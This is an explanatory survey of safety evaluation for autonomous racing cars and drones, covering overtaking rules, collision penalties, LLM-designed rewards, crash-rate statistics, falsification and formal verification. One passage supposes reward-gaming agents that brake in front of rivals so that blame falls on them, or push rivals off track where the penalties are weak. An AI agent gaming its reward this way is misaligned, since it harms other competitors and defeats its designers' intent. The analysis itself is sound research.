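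Prignoli, Borrelli and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Autonomous Racing*, write rules for this situation as constraints on a planner. The attacker gains right of way once it is within a set distance of the defender along the track and far enough to one side. From then on, the defender must leave a set width free on that side, or the width that was free at that moment if that was less. The attacker is responsible for avoiding collisions throughout. These duties are compatible only if the set distance is long enough for the attacker to brake in time for any legal block. In the example, the distance between the cars' centres must be at least 8 m, which is the 3.5 m gap plus a car length of 4.5 m.

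In simulation, an attacker that took account of the defender's duty to yield overtook more effectively than attackers that ignored the rules or treated the defender's path as fixed. Other races use simpler rules. *ARGOS* (2024) limits the number of blocks during an overtake, because a leader that could block without limit would stay in front. In the Indy Autonomous Challenge, a competition for full-size driverless cars, the defender had to keep to the inner line. The car in *er.autopilot 1.0* (2023) stayed on its normal racing line until it was close to the rival, instead of planning from the start to pass on the outside, because that part of the track tends to be dirtier and have less grip.

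Huang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Play in the Fast Lane*, tested what happens when only one driver knows the rules. Their simulation counts the attacker as blocked when the defender is ahead and the cars' centres are at most 1.8 m apart sideways, which is one car's width. They define two rules of sportsmanship:

- The one-motion rule forbids a second block. The defender breaks it if the attacker is free, then blocked, then free, then blocked again.
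- The enough-space rule forbids the defender to block an attacker that is near the edge of the track and more than 1.5 m/s faster.

Each driver chooses between the two sides of the track several times over six seconds. A search program looks for the best choices, and the defender loses points for breaking a rule that it knows. The researchers ran 50 random starts on a straight and 50 in a corner. The results on the straight were:

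| Who knows the rule | Attacker's final lead, one-motion | Violation rate | Attacker's final lead, enough-space | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2.10 m | 4% | −2.10 m | 16% |
| Both | 4.27 m | 0% | 1.46 m | 0% |
| Attacker only | −2.10 m | 94% | −2.10 m | 36% |
| Defender only | −2.10 m | 0% | −0.52 m | 0% |

On average, the attacker finished in front only when both drivers knew the one-motion rule, and the same was true in the corner. When only the attacker knew the rule, it tried to pass after the first block and the defender blocked again, so an agent that relies on such a rule needs to know that its rivals follow it.

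This experiment measures fairness better than it measures collisions. The planner keeps the cars' centres at least 1.8 m apart, so an illegal block makes the attacker lose its place but doesn't cause a crash. A distance of 1.8 m would also let two cars of normal length overlap nose to tail. The one-motion formula depends only on the cars' relative positions. If the defender drives straight and the attacker weaves in and out behind it, the formula counts two blocks, which puts the defender at fault.

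### Putting a price on contact in Gran Turismo

An agent that learns from many rivals still needs a reward that discourages contact. Designers of Gran Turismo agents have used three kinds of penalty for touching another car. Lee and colleagues combine a fixed penalty of 6 points with one of 0.5 times the square of the speed difference. GT Sophy, an earlier agent that beat top human players, also has a fixed penalty, but its squared penalty applies only if a program estimates that the agent was at fault.

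The fixed penalty discourages all contact equally, so an agent that is about to hit someone has no reason to brake first. The penalty also applies when a rival drives into the agent. This teaches the agent to keep clear of reckless drivers, but it may make the agent too quick to give up a place it fairly holds.

The squared penalty mainly discourages hard impacts. If speeds are in metres per second, an agent loses 50 points for a contact at a relative speed of 10 m/s and half a point for one at 1 m/s. With this penalty alone, an agent could lean on a rival at nearly equal speed and push it off the track while losing almost no points. GT Sophy's penalty uses the difference between the cars' velocities, which includes direction. Two cars that meet at an angle of 10 degrees, both at 50 m/s, have the same speed, but their velocities differ by 8.7 m/s.

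A penalty based on fault lets an agent race closely without being penalized for other drivers' mistakes, but it depends on an accurate estimate of fault. If the program always assigns fault to the car behind, an agent could gain by braking in front of a rival so that the rival hits it. The constant penalty makes this less attractive because it applies regardless of fault.

As with wall penalties, the agent can still benefit from contact if the reward it gains exceeds the penalty. Lee and colleagues also give 3 points for each metre gained on a rival that is between 40 m ahead and 20 m behind. A complete pass through this range earns the agent 180 points, while a single contact at a speed difference of 10 m/s loses it 56. If hitting the rival is the only way past, the agent gains more than it loses, ignoring discounting and any harm to its own progress. If it could also pass cleanly a little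 later, contact only saves it time.

Lee and colleagues measure sportsmanship by the total time the agent spends touching other cars. In their tests, the agent started at the back of a 20-car grid. On the Sarthe circuit, it won by a larger margin than a human champion did in most of his races, but it spent more time in contact. They attribute the extra contact to chance differences at the crowded first corner. Contact time doesn't show who caused a collision, so it can't show whether the agent drove worse or was unlucky.

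### Letting a language model write the reward

Choosing all these penalties by hand takes experts a long time. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, gave the job to a language model. Their instruction was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". The system then repeated these steps four times:

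1. The language model writes ten reward functions as computer code.
2. A filter keeps the five that agree best with earlier judgements about which agents drove better.
3. Reinforcement learning trains an agent with each of the five.
4. A model that can interpret video compares the agents in pairs and picks the best.
5. A person describes how that agent drives, and the language model uses the comments to improve the reward.

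The researchers then trained a final agent with the last reward function for five times as long. They repeated the process ten times and compared the results with GT Sophy. They counted an agent as valid if it spent no more time in contact with other cars, and no more time off the track, than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

| Method | Valid agents | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
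| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward function per round | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Full system without human comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Human comments made the biggest difference. Without them, agents tended to exceed the limits on contact and time off the track, even though all 200 reward functions that Ma, Subramanian and colleagues examined from the full system contained a term for avoiding collisions. Including this term isn't enough, because its weight and the other rewards also matter. In one test, they adjusted the weights of a poor reward function until its scores almost perfectly matched those of a good one. The retrained agent finished higher but collided more.

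The video model agreed with human experts in 74% of comparisons, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (79%). The filter probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 earlier judgements to work reliably and each round supplied only ten.

"Valid" is a weaker standard than it sounds. Each agent drove 100 races, but the evaluation kept only the middle half by performance, so it could easily exclude a race that the agent ruined by causing a pile-up. The limits also restrict how long contact lasts, not who caused it, so an agent could meet them while causing most of its collisions.

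### Two drones and one gate

Two drones 0.30 m wide can fly side by side through a gate with a 1.5 m opening, with 0.30 m between them and 0.30 m on either side. An agent that plans for the worst case can't do this, because a rival accelerating at 20 m/s² could close the gap between them in 0.17 seconds, and the frame leaves the agent little room to move away. The agent therefore has to let the rival go first, and if both drones follow this rule, neither enters.

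A rule could give priority to the drone closer to the gate. The other drone would have to yield early, because from 20 m/s it needs 0.32 seconds of full braking, during which it flies 5.3 m, to drop 1 m behind where it would otherwise have been. The rule would also need a tiebreaker. In the study by Geles and colleagues, ties occur at the start of every race because all the drones start at the same distance from the first gate.

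Geles and colleagues used no priority rule. They compared five ways of training drones to race each other, all based on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

- Single-agent training: the drone learns alone and can't observe rivals.
- Independent PPO: four drones learn together, each with its own policy.
- Fictitious self-play: the drone races against earlier versions of itself.
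- League play: 75% of the time, the opponents are earlier versions of the drone. Otherwise they come from a fixed league of 20 policies, four with single-agent training and 16 with independent PPO.
- League play without an attention encoder, the part of the network that lets a policy handle any number of rivals in any order.

In league play, the drone first learns to fly while its rivals are invisible and can't collide with it. They become solid later in training. Newer versions of the drone appear more often as opponents, but older ones still appear, so it keeps practising against weaker rivals. Training took 200 million steps and about 27 hours on one graphics card.

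### The simulated races

The researchers took four policies from each method and simulated 64,000 four-drone races, running each of 1,000 line-ups from 64 sets of starting positions. They also raced each policy against copies of itself. Their main measure was *race completion*, the share of a three-lap race that a drone covers before a crash ends it.

| Training | Average lap | Mixed line-ups | Four copies of one policy |
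|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent | 4.93 s | Failed to complete most races | 85% chance of a collision at the first gate |
| Independent PPO | 5.02 s | Unreliable against unfamiliar rivals | About 60% completion |
| Fictitious self-play | 5.06 s | About 80% completion | About 90% completion |
| League play | 4.96 s | Highest completion | About 90% completion |

The single-agent policies crashed so often at the first gate because identical drones that ignore each other head for the same point. Four policies trained together with independent PPO almost never collided, because each had settled on its own line, but four copies of one of them all took the same line. The policies had learned an arrangement that worked only with their training partners.

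Policies trained with league play were only 0.03 seconds a lap slower than those trained alone. They also performed better with more drones than they had trained with, although their completion rate fell to 56% with eight. Averaged over races with one to eight copies of the policy, their crash rate was 23.3%, compared with 78.0% for the single-agent policies. Without the attention encoder, the drones hit gates more often than they hit each other.

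These results are strong evidence that practice against varied rivals helps. However, the number of races makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because all the rivals came from the same 20 policies. League play also had an advantage because its training had included rivals of two of the other types. A rival with an entirely different style, such as deliberate blocking, could lead to more crashes.

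### What the drones pay for a collision

The study's reward does not take fault into account. A drone earns 1 point for each metre of progress towards the next gate. If it collides with another drone, it loses 1 point plus 0.01 for each metre per second of its own speed. At 15 m/s, roughly the average speed in these races, the penalty is 1.15 points, slightly more than the reward for a metre of progress. The collision also ends the episode nine times out of ten. A drone that keeps flying at 15 m/s earns 0.30 points at each of its 50 steps per second, and its future progress is worth about 20 points after discounting. The drones therefore avoid each other mainly because a crash stops them from earning these future points.

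Flying close to a rival has a price too. When the distance d to the nearest drone is below 0.20 m, the penalty at each step is

(0.01·v + 1)·e^(−7(d − 0.1)/0.1),

where v is the drone's speed and 0.1 m is the collision radius. At 15 m/s, this comes to 0.001 points at 0.20 m, 0.035 at 0.15 m and 1.15 at 0.10 m. It exceeds the reward for progress only in the last 2 cm, so it barely discourages close racing.

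The 10 cm collision radius is about the distance from one drone's centre to its outer edge, since its motors are 11.8 cm apart and its propellers are 7.4 cm across. Two such drones can therefore touch when their centres are almost 20 cm apart. If d is the distance between centres, the propellers could overlap by several centimetres before the simulator records a collision. If d is the distance from one drone's centre to the other's outer edge, the 10 cm threshold is about right. The formula is consistent with both definitions, and crash rates could differ considerably between them.

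The reward also gives the drones little reason to fight for position. Leading a four-drone race earns only 0.0075 points more per step than being last, which equals the reward for 7.5 mm of progress. A drone that gained much more from being first might take more risks.

### Races against a human champion

Geles and colleagues then flew the league-play policy on real drones against Marvin Schaepper, five-time Swiss national drone racing champion. Flying alone, both finished every trial, with best three-lap times of 16.065 seconds for the policy and 17.109 seconds for Schaepper. In five races between one policy-flown drone and Schaepper, the policy's completion rate was 100% and his was 53%. In four races with three policy-flown drones against him, the completion rates were 92% for the drones and 58% for Schaepper.

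Schaepper was usually behind and took more risks to catch up, often hitting a gate or losing control. He said that falling behind early forces pilots onto riskier lines. The policy flew more reliably in these races, but it was rarely behind a faster opponent. The autonomous drones also received every competitor's position from a motion-capture system, while Schaepper saw only the view from his drone's camera.

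In one of the one-on-one races, the policy's drone and Schaepper's drone touched in mid-air. The policy still had 100% completion because the contact didn't stop it from finishing. A specification that forbids contact would count that race as a failure. Race completion also doesn't show who caused the contact, or whether a drone that crashed was the one at fault.

Average completion can also be higher than the share of flights that finished. In races between four league-play drones, completion averaged 90.87% over 12 flights of 21 gates each, which means the drones passed 229 of 252 gates and missed 23. A drone can miss at most 21 gates in one flight, so at least two of the 12 flights were incomplete and at most 83% were complete.

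In the simulated races, the single-agent policies took the most first places despite their crashes, so completing more races does not guarantee winning more. Suppose a risky policy wins 40% of its races and crashes in the other 60%, while a cautious one wins 30%, comes second in 60% and crashes in 10%. The risky policy is better if only wins count, but if a race awards 10 points for a win, 6 for second place and none for a crash, the cautious policy averages 6.6 points a race and the risky one 4.

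## Testing for collisions in simulation

A crash rate depends on the test as well as on the agent. Before the first run, a tester has to decide what counts as a collision, which layouts to use, where each run starts and what disturbances it includes, how often the simulator checks for contact, and what to report besides collisions. Leaving any of these undecided can make an agent look safer than it is.

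### What to settle before the first run

Suppose a drone touches something in 6 of 100 flights, and 4 of these contacts happen at less than 1 m/s. A tester who sees the results before choosing the speed at which a contact counts as a crash can report a crash rate of either 6% or 2%. Choosing which version of a policy to report after the test can also make the crash rate look too low. Suppose a training program has saved 20 versions, each of which crashes in 5% of runs, and the tester tries every version in 50 runs. There is an 80% chance that at least one version completes all 50 runs without a crash. To report that version's crash rate fairly, the tester has to test it again in fresh runs.

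Test layouts should be new to the agent, because a policy can memorize the bends of its training track. *Robust Global-Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (2026) uses one track in F1TENTH's simulator for training and another for testing. New layouts lose their value if developers keep using them to decide which changes to make. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) warn in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that repeated use of a small set of test cases often leads to overfitting.

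A policy's crash rate can be almost anything, depending on the starting states. For the drone flying toward the pole at 20 m/s, a policy that only brakes never crashes if every run starts more than 10.20 m from the pole's axis, and always crashes if every run starts 5 m from it. The tester should list starts in inevitable collision states separately, because every policy crashes from them.

Disturbances need to be specified just as precisely. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) describes a simulated racing car that starts at 270 km/h, 100 m behind a rival at 220 km/h. As the car begins to overtake, the simulator cuts off its GPS and optical sensors and delays other motion data by 100 milliseconds, during which the car travels 7.5 m. The car sways slightly, completes the pass and stops safely. This run shows that the car can survive that combination of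 faults, but estimating a crash rate would require many runs with varied speeds, gaps and faults.

The recorded crash rate also depends on how often the simulator checks for collisions. In the earlier example of the drone and the pole, the simulator misses 4% of crashes with 100 checks a second and 84% with 10. If the true crash rate is 10%, the recorded rate is about 9.6% with 100 checks a second and 1.6% with 10.

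A crash rate means little without speed and task success, since a car can avoid crashing by not moving. The F1TENTH test mentioned above records how often the car collides, leaves the track or comes unsafely close to its rival. It also records success, which requires at least one pass within the time limit without a collision or leaving the track. Comparisons also depend on whether crashes are counted per lap or per hour. Two cars that each crash once in 100 laps have the same crash rate per lap, but if one takes 20 seconds a lap and the other 40, the slower car has half as many crashes per hour.

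### What zero crashes show

In *Safe, Aggressive Quadrotor Flight via Reachability-based Trajectory Design*, Kousik, Holmes and Vasudevan (2019) flew a simulated quadcopter through 500 random worlds without a crash. Each world was 80 m long, 20 m wide and 10 m high and contained 120 box-shaped obstacles. The quadcopter flew at up to 5 m/s and could detect obstacles within 12 m. Every plan ended in a hover, so if the planner didn't find a new safe plan in time, the quadcopter completed the old one and stopped.

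The simulator checked for collisions separately from the planner, so a mistake in the planner's geometry would not make the simulator miss the resulting collisions. The simulation advanced in steps of 5 milliseconds, during which a vehicle at full speed moved 2.5 cm. If the simulator checked at every step, it could miss only grazes up to 1.25 cm deep.

If the true crash rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

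p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who have seen no complications in n operations, where n is more than 30, use 3/n as the approximate upper 95% confidence limit on the complication rate. For 500 flights without a crash, the limit on the crash rate is 0.6%. A planner that crashes on average once in 1,000 flights would still have a 61% chance of completing 500 flights without a crash.

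Supporting a claim of at most one crash in 100,000 flights takes about 300,000 flights without a crash. If each flight lasts 16 seconds, the time needed to cover 80 m at 5 m/s, the test takes 56 days of flying, or nearly two days on a simulator that runs 30 times faster than real time. If one crash happens, the total rises to about 474,000 flights. A drone has to be considerably safer than the claim to have a good chance of passing. One that only just meets the requirement has a 5% chance of passing the 300,000-flight test, while one that crashes once in a million flights has a 74% chance.

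These bounds assume independent runs. Suppose a tester uses 50 layouts and starts ten flights in each from slightly different positions. If the layout alone determines whether the drone crashes, the 500 flights contain only 50 independent results, and the upper bound is about 6% instead of 0.6%. In practice, the correct bound usually lies between these two values. Repeating a run with the same random seed adds no information, because a deterministic simulator produces the same flight again.

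Kousik and colleagues tested two versions of their planner in the 500 worlds. One allowed a fixed 0.1 m for the drone's deviation from its plan, and the other calculated the allowance for each manoeuvre. The drone didn't crash with either version. The results can't be pooled into 1,000 flights to claim a bound of 0.3%, because the flights share the same worlds and the planners differ. The bound also applies only to worlds that the same random generator would produce, at the same speeds, so it doesn't give a crash rate for a drone racing through gates at 20 m/s.

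The version with the fixed allowance reached the goal in 84.8% of the worlds, and the other in 91.2%. Neither version could have reached 100%, because some worlds had no route to the goal. But the second version succeeded in 32 more worlds, so at least 32 of the first version's 76 failures were avoidable. Reporting only "zero crashes" would have hidden this difference.

### Searching for a crash

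Random testing finds rare failures slowly, so testers also search for them deliberately. In *falsification*, a program searches for a starting state and a series of disturbances that make the agent violate its specification. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the usual method, minimising the robustness value. For "never collide", this value is the smallest clearance during the run. If changes to the wind make a drone miss a pole by 30 cm, then 12 cm, then 4 cm, the shrinking clearance can guide the search towards a crash, whereas a record that only showed three flights without a crash could not.

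The robustness value can have sharp corners and many local minima, so these programs mostly avoid gradients. One alternative is simulated annealing, which makes random changes and keeps those that lower the clearance. It sometimes keeps a change that raises the clearance, to escape a local minimum. In *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), the search stops at the first negative robustness value, and 300 attempts without improvement are taken as a sign of a local minimum. A search that gets stuck in a local minimum doesn't show that the agent is safe, because other conditions may still cause a crash.

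Full simulations are slow, so a program can first screen tests with a faster model. In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) looked for arrangements of two obstacles that make a drone running the PX4-Avoidance software fly too close to one of them. They trained a small neural network on 2,716 random arrangements, each described by ten numbers, to predict the drone's smallest clearance. Their program uses the network to pick arrangements that differ from each other and have a predicted clearance below 1.5 m, and runs only those in the full simulator. To reuse the network for other missions, the program rotates and shifts each mission so that part of its path lines up with the path used in training.

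The drone came within 1.5 m of an obstacle in an average of 42% of the chosen arrangements, compared with about 10% of random ones. The predictions worked less well for missions with different flight paths, because the drone's behaviour also depends on how it approaches the obstacles.

A failure is informative only if the agent could have avoided it. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) describes a generator that puts one obstacle in the drone's path and a second nearby, at right angles to the first. The second must be close enough to keep the drone near the first, but not so close that the planner may fail to find a route.

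A tester can train an adversary to test how well a car avoids other vehicles. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) trained cars in TORCS to hit a particular opponent. The adversary earned 200 points for a collision and lost points in proportion to its distance from the target. It took an average of 22.44 seconds to hit a car that planned ahead with a model, and 51.31 seconds to hit one with a learned policy. It also needed more training against the learned policy, 890 episodes compared with 470. But its best total reward was higher against that policy, which Behzadan and Munir interpret as a sign of weaker robustness, so the same car doesn't come out ahead on every measure.

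No car can rule out contact with a determined rival, so a tester who wants to determine fault has to make the adversary follow the racing rules or examine each collision afterwards. Behzadan and Munir also suggest rewarding an adversary for making the tested car hit something else, while penalising the adversary for its own collisions. In a race, such an adversary might learn to force its rivals into the wall without touching them.

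### Turning rare failures into a crash rate

Failures found by search don't show how often a system crashes, because the search picks dangerous conditions rather than likely ones. The 42% and 10% in Shrinah and colleagues' study came from the same drone software and differ because of how the programs chose the obstacles. In the simulated annealing study, the researchers picked formulas that the search could violate in 55% to 90% of attempts, so a high failure rate there is weak evidence of how often the system fails in normal use.

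A tester can correct for this by weighting each crash. Suppose strong gusts occur in one flight in 1,000, but the tester includes them in half the test flights. The drone crashes in 20% of the flights with gusts and never without them, so 10% of the test flights end in a crash. Each crash should count as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a crash, which gives the correct crash rate of 0.02%. This method, *importance sampling*, requires the tester to know how likely the dangerous conditions are.

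Norden and colleagues use a related method, *adaptive multilevel splitting*, which finds the dangerous conditions and estimates their probability together. For a drone that must avoid a pole, it works like this:

1. Draw many sets of conditions, such as wind and starting position, from a stated probability distribution. Simulate a flight with each and record its smallest clearance.
2. Sort the flights by clearance and set a threshold that a chosen share of them, such as half, fall below. If this threshold would be negative, use zero instead.
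3. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the share of flights below the threshold.
4. If the threshold is zero, stop. The running estimate is the crash probability.
5. Otherwise, discard the flights above the threshold and replace them with copies of randomly chosen flights below it.
6. Make several small random changes to the conditions of each copy and simulate the flight after each change. Reject any change that lifts the clearance above the threshold, and accept the others with probabilities that keep the conditions true to the original distribution. Then return to step 2.

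Suppose the program uses 1,000 flights and keeps half of them in each of 16 rounds. In the 17th round the threshold reaches zero, and 65% of the flights collide. The estimated collision probability is 0.5¹⁶ × 0.65, or about one in 100,000 flights. With ten changes to each copy, the program simulates 81,000 flights in total. In the ideal case, the estimate has a standard error of 13%. Plain random testing would need about 6 million flights for the same precision.

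The ideal case requires the changes in step 6 to make the copies practically independent. The program can also miss a type of crash if none of the early flights comes near it. For instance, if the surviving flights all pass close to the left side of a gate, small changes may never produce a rarer failure on the right. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies splitting to temporal-logic rules. It replaces discarded runs with copies of the others and simulates the copies again from an intermediate moment.

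Norden and colleagues tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, in simulated motorway traffic. They estimated one failure per 1,250 miles with about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods require. They drew the traffic conditions from a model of human driving. The distribution to use for rivals in a race is less obvious, and the crash rate can change considerably if the tester assumes that more of them block or brake late.

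### How bad the worst runs are

Counting crashes does not distinguish a car that misses a wall by 1 cm from one that misses it by 1 m. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, instead measured how close a simulated F1/10 car came to the walls when each of six neural networks steered it around a right-hand bend. The car had to keep a minimum distance from the walls at all times. The shortfall of a run is this minimum minus the smallest distance the car kept, so a negative shortfall means the car stayed farther from the walls than required.

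Their main measure is the *value at risk* at the 90% level, which is the shortfall that 90% of runs don't exceed. They also calculated the conditional value at risk, the average shortfall over the worst 10% of runs. They simulated 50,000 runs for each network with each of three models of the lidar:

- Noise only: each of the 21 beams returns the true distance plus a small random error. The networks had trained with this model.
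- Lost beams: five randomly chosen beams fail for the whole run, as if they had hit reflective surfaces.
- Learned scans: a neural network trained on real scans from a hallway generates the readings.

To be 95% confident of not underestimating the value at risk, they use a slightly higher percentile of the recorded shortfalls. For 50,000 runs, their formula gives the 91.6th percentile instead of the 90th. For 500 runs, it would give a percentile above 100, so a sample that small would provide no bound. The table shows the resulting values at risk in centimetres.

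| Network | Noise only | Lost beams | Learned scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.1 | 11.1 | 12.2 |
| 2 | −5.9 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| 3 | −3.7 | 16.5 | 11.9 |
| 4 | −9.1 | 2.6 | 10.6 |
| 5 | −6.7 | 4.1 | 8.0 |
| 6 | −5.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 |

All six networks kept the required distance at this level with noise only, but none did with the other two models. A negative value still allows violations in up to about 8% of the recorded runs. Network 1 had the best result with noise only, but with learned scans it came at least 12 cm too close in more than 8% of its runs. Network 6 was second to last with noise only and did best with learned scans. The noise-only results in the first column would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a network.

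Network 4's worst runs with lost beams were an early sign that it would do worse than networks 5 and 6 with learned scans. It had the lowest value at risk with lost beams, but its average shortfall over the worst 10% of those runs was 10.6 cm, higher than for the other two.

Cleaveland and colleagues tested how realistic the learned scans were by comparing the resulting steering commands with those from real scans. The learned scans gave the closest match of the three lidar models for all six networks, though clear differences remained for network 5. The researchers also proved an upper bound on the risk under one lidar model, based on the risk under another and on how far the car's trajectories differ between the two. The bound was correct but loose. For network 6 with learned scans, the bound on the shortfall was 81 cm, while the direct estimate was 5.5 cm.

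### What benchmark suites record

Benchmark suites let researchers test different agents on the same tasks, but the suites differ in which events they count as violations. Ji and colleagues include a racing car among the robots in Safety-Gymnasium. Its obstacles include pillars, marked areas, fragile vases that the car must not touch or move, and boundaries where only crossing outwards counts as a violation.

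The UAV Testing Competition, which has run since 2024, scores test generators rather than drones. A generator scores well if it finds varied obstacle layouts that bring the drone close to an obstacle. Shrinah and colleagues use the competition for their comparisons.

| Suite | What it records or penalises |
|---|---|
| F1TENTH Gym | Overlap with another car, or a time to reach the wall below a threshold |
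| TORCS | Damage, which depends on the speed and angle of impact |
| MetaDrive | Any collision, or leaving the road |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Contact, entering a zone, crossing a boundary or moving too fast, depending on the task |
| safe-control-gym | Violation of constraints that the user specifies |
| UAV Testing Competition | The smallest clearance to any obstacle |
| MuJoCo-Drones-Gym, racing task | No collision term in the listed reward |

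The same run can therefore be safe in one suite and unsafe in another. A racing drone that flies through the centre of a gate with a 1.5 m opening is less than 1.5 m from the frame, so every successful pass would count as critical under the threshold of Shrinah and colleagues. A car that slides off the road onto open ground incurs a cost in MetaDrive, but F1TENTH's test registers a collision only if the car is about to hit a wall or touches another car.

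Suites also differ in which disturbances they offer. According to Ji and colleagues, safe-control-gym lets users disturb a robot's commands, its state and physical properties such as its mass. So two agents with the same score on the same suite may have faced quite different tests, and their scores are comparable only if the researchers report the disturbance settings.

### A racing policy at an intersection

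Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a car that learns to race also learns to avoid collisions on roads. They trained two policies on a simulated track with 15 other cars. One overtook cars driving in the same direction, and the other drove against the traffic. The reward increased with the square of the throttle. A collision ended the episode but carried no penalty. The only penalty was for swinging the steering from one extreme to the other between two steps, which the simulator allowed but a real car cannot do.

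The researchers report no crash rate from the simulator. They put the policies straight onto a tenth-scale car and had another car approach it at an intersection from the right, head-on or from the left. The baseline was a planner that repeatedly optimised a short path with a simple car model. Each method had ten trials per direction at 1 m/s:

| Method | From the right | Head-on | From the left |
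|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Policy trained with the traffic | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Policy trained against the traffic | 8 | 6 | 7 |

The numbers are successful avoidances out of ten. In the side collisions, the learned policies beat the planner by a single trial, which is no evidence of a real difference. In the head-on collisions, the policy trained against the traffic succeeded twice as often as the other learned policy, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance more than a third of the time if the two were equally good. That policy's 6 to 1 lead over the planner is stronger evidence, though 6 successes in 10 trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 26% and 88%.

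The trials also don't test whether the car can manoeuvre at the limit of its tyres' grip, which is the main skill that training on a racetrack is meant to teach. A car that turns on a radius of 1 m at 1 m/s accelerates sideways at only 1 m/s², about a tenth of gravity.

Sivashangaran and colleagues attribute the planner's head-on failures to its computing time of 13.2 milliseconds per command, compared with 0.206 milliseconds for the learned policies. But if both cars drive at 1 m/s, the gap shrinks by less than 3 cm in that time. The planner's simple car model or short planning horizon may have mattered more. The researchers could test whether the delay caused the failures by running the planner in a simulator that pauses while it computes.

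## Proving that a simulated agent cannot crash, and what the proof is worth outside

However many runs a tester simulates, some starting positions remain untested. *Closed-loop verification* follows a whole set of states at once instead of one run at a time. If no state in the set becomes unsafe, the vehicle cannot crash in the simulator from any of the chosen starting positions. The loop is "closed" because the proof covers the network, sensors and vehicle together. A proof about the network alone might show that small changes in the laser readings cause only small changes in steering, but the car could still hit the wall.

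### Following a set of states around the loop

For a car that steers by laser, a verification program works like this:

1. Enclose the starting states in a simple shape, such as a box that contains every permitted position, heading and speed.
2. Pass the box through the sensor model. This gives a range of possible distances for each laser ray.
3. Pass those ranges through the network to get a range of steering commands.
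4. Pass the box and the commands through the equations of motion. The result is a new box that contains every state the car could reach before the next command.
5. Compare the new box with the unsafe set. If they overlap, stop without a proof.
6. Otherwise, return to the second step with the states at the next command, until the time limit.

Each step must keep every state the car can reach, though it may add states the car can't reach. Because the resulting enclosure is an over-approximation, it proves the car safe if it doesn't overlap the unsafe set, but an overlap doesn't show whether the car is safe.

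The sensor model causes much of the difficulty. If a wall is 0.75 m to the side of the car, a ray that meets it at 10 degrees gives a reading of 4.32 m, and one that meets it at 9 degrees gives 4.79 m, so one degree of uncertainty in the car's heading adds nearly half a metre of uncertainty to the reading. For a ray that points straight at the wall, the same degree changes the reading by about 0.1 mm. Near a corner, the uncertainty may also allow a ray to hit either of two walls. The program then has to follow both cases, and in the worst case the number of cases doubles with every ray.

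### Why enclosures grow

Suppose a car drives down a corridor 1.5 m wide. Its centre must stay at least 0.3 m from either wall, so it can be at most 0.45 m off the corridor's centre line. The car starts up to 0.10 m off the line, and its policy halves the offset at every step. After ten steps, the offset is at most 0.1 mm.

A program that calculates with plain intervals can't prove this policy safe. It subtracts a correction between −0.05 and 0.05 m from an offset between −0.10 and 0.10 m, and gets a range from −0.15 to 0.15 m. That range allows for a car that is 0.10 m to the left and steers further left, which the policy never does. The range grows by half at each step and extends past 0.45 m on both sides at the fourth.

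Splitting the starting set delays the failure. If the program divides the 20 cm range into 20 pieces and follows each piece separately, the enclosures stay within bounds for 11 steps instead of three. But keeping them within bounds for 70 steps, or 7 seconds at ten commands a second, would require pieces less than a trillionth of a metre wide.

A better solution is to track how the correction depends on the offset. The program can write the starting offset as 0.10·s, where s is a number between −1 and 1. The next offset is then 0.10·s − 0.05·s = 0.05·s, and the range shrinks as it should. A *Taylor model* extends this idea to curved functions by combining a polynomial in the starting values with an interval that covers the polynomial's error.

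A polynomial only approximates a network or the motion of a turning car, so the error interval still grows over time. Splitting the set is more effective here, because halving its width cuts the error of a straight-line approximation to a smooth function to about a quarter. Each piece then needs a separate calculation.

### The corridor proof of 2019

Ivanov and colleagues applied this method to their F1/10 car. The car started somewhere in a 20 cm range across the middle of a corridor and drove for 7 seconds, long enough to reach top speed, turn right and get about halfway down the next corridor. The program had to prove that the car never came within 0.3 m of a wall.

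Twelve networks used 21 laser rays and had two hidden layers of either 64 or 128 neurons. Half were trained with DDPG and half with TD3, a later variant designed to make training more stable. Another four TD3 networks used 41 or 61 rays. The verification tool, Verisig, rewrites a network as a system of differential equations, so that a program that computes bounds on the car's motion can also bound the network's output. This works only for networks built from smooth functions.

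Ivanov and colleagues first split the starting range into pieces 5 mm wide. If the proof failed, they tried 2 mm and then 1 mm, and gave up after ten hours on the smallest pieces.

| Networks | Rays | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, 64 neurons per layer | 21 | 3 of 3 proved, with 5 mm pieces |
| TD3, 128 neurons per layer | 21 | 2 of 3 proved, with 5 mm pieces; the software crashed on the third |
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer | 21 | 2 of 3 proved, with 2 mm pieces |
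| DDPG, 128 neurons per layer | 21 | None of 3 proved |
| TD3, 64 neurons per layer | 41 | 98 of 100 pieces proved for the one network |
| TD3, 128 neurons per layer | 41 | Not proved |
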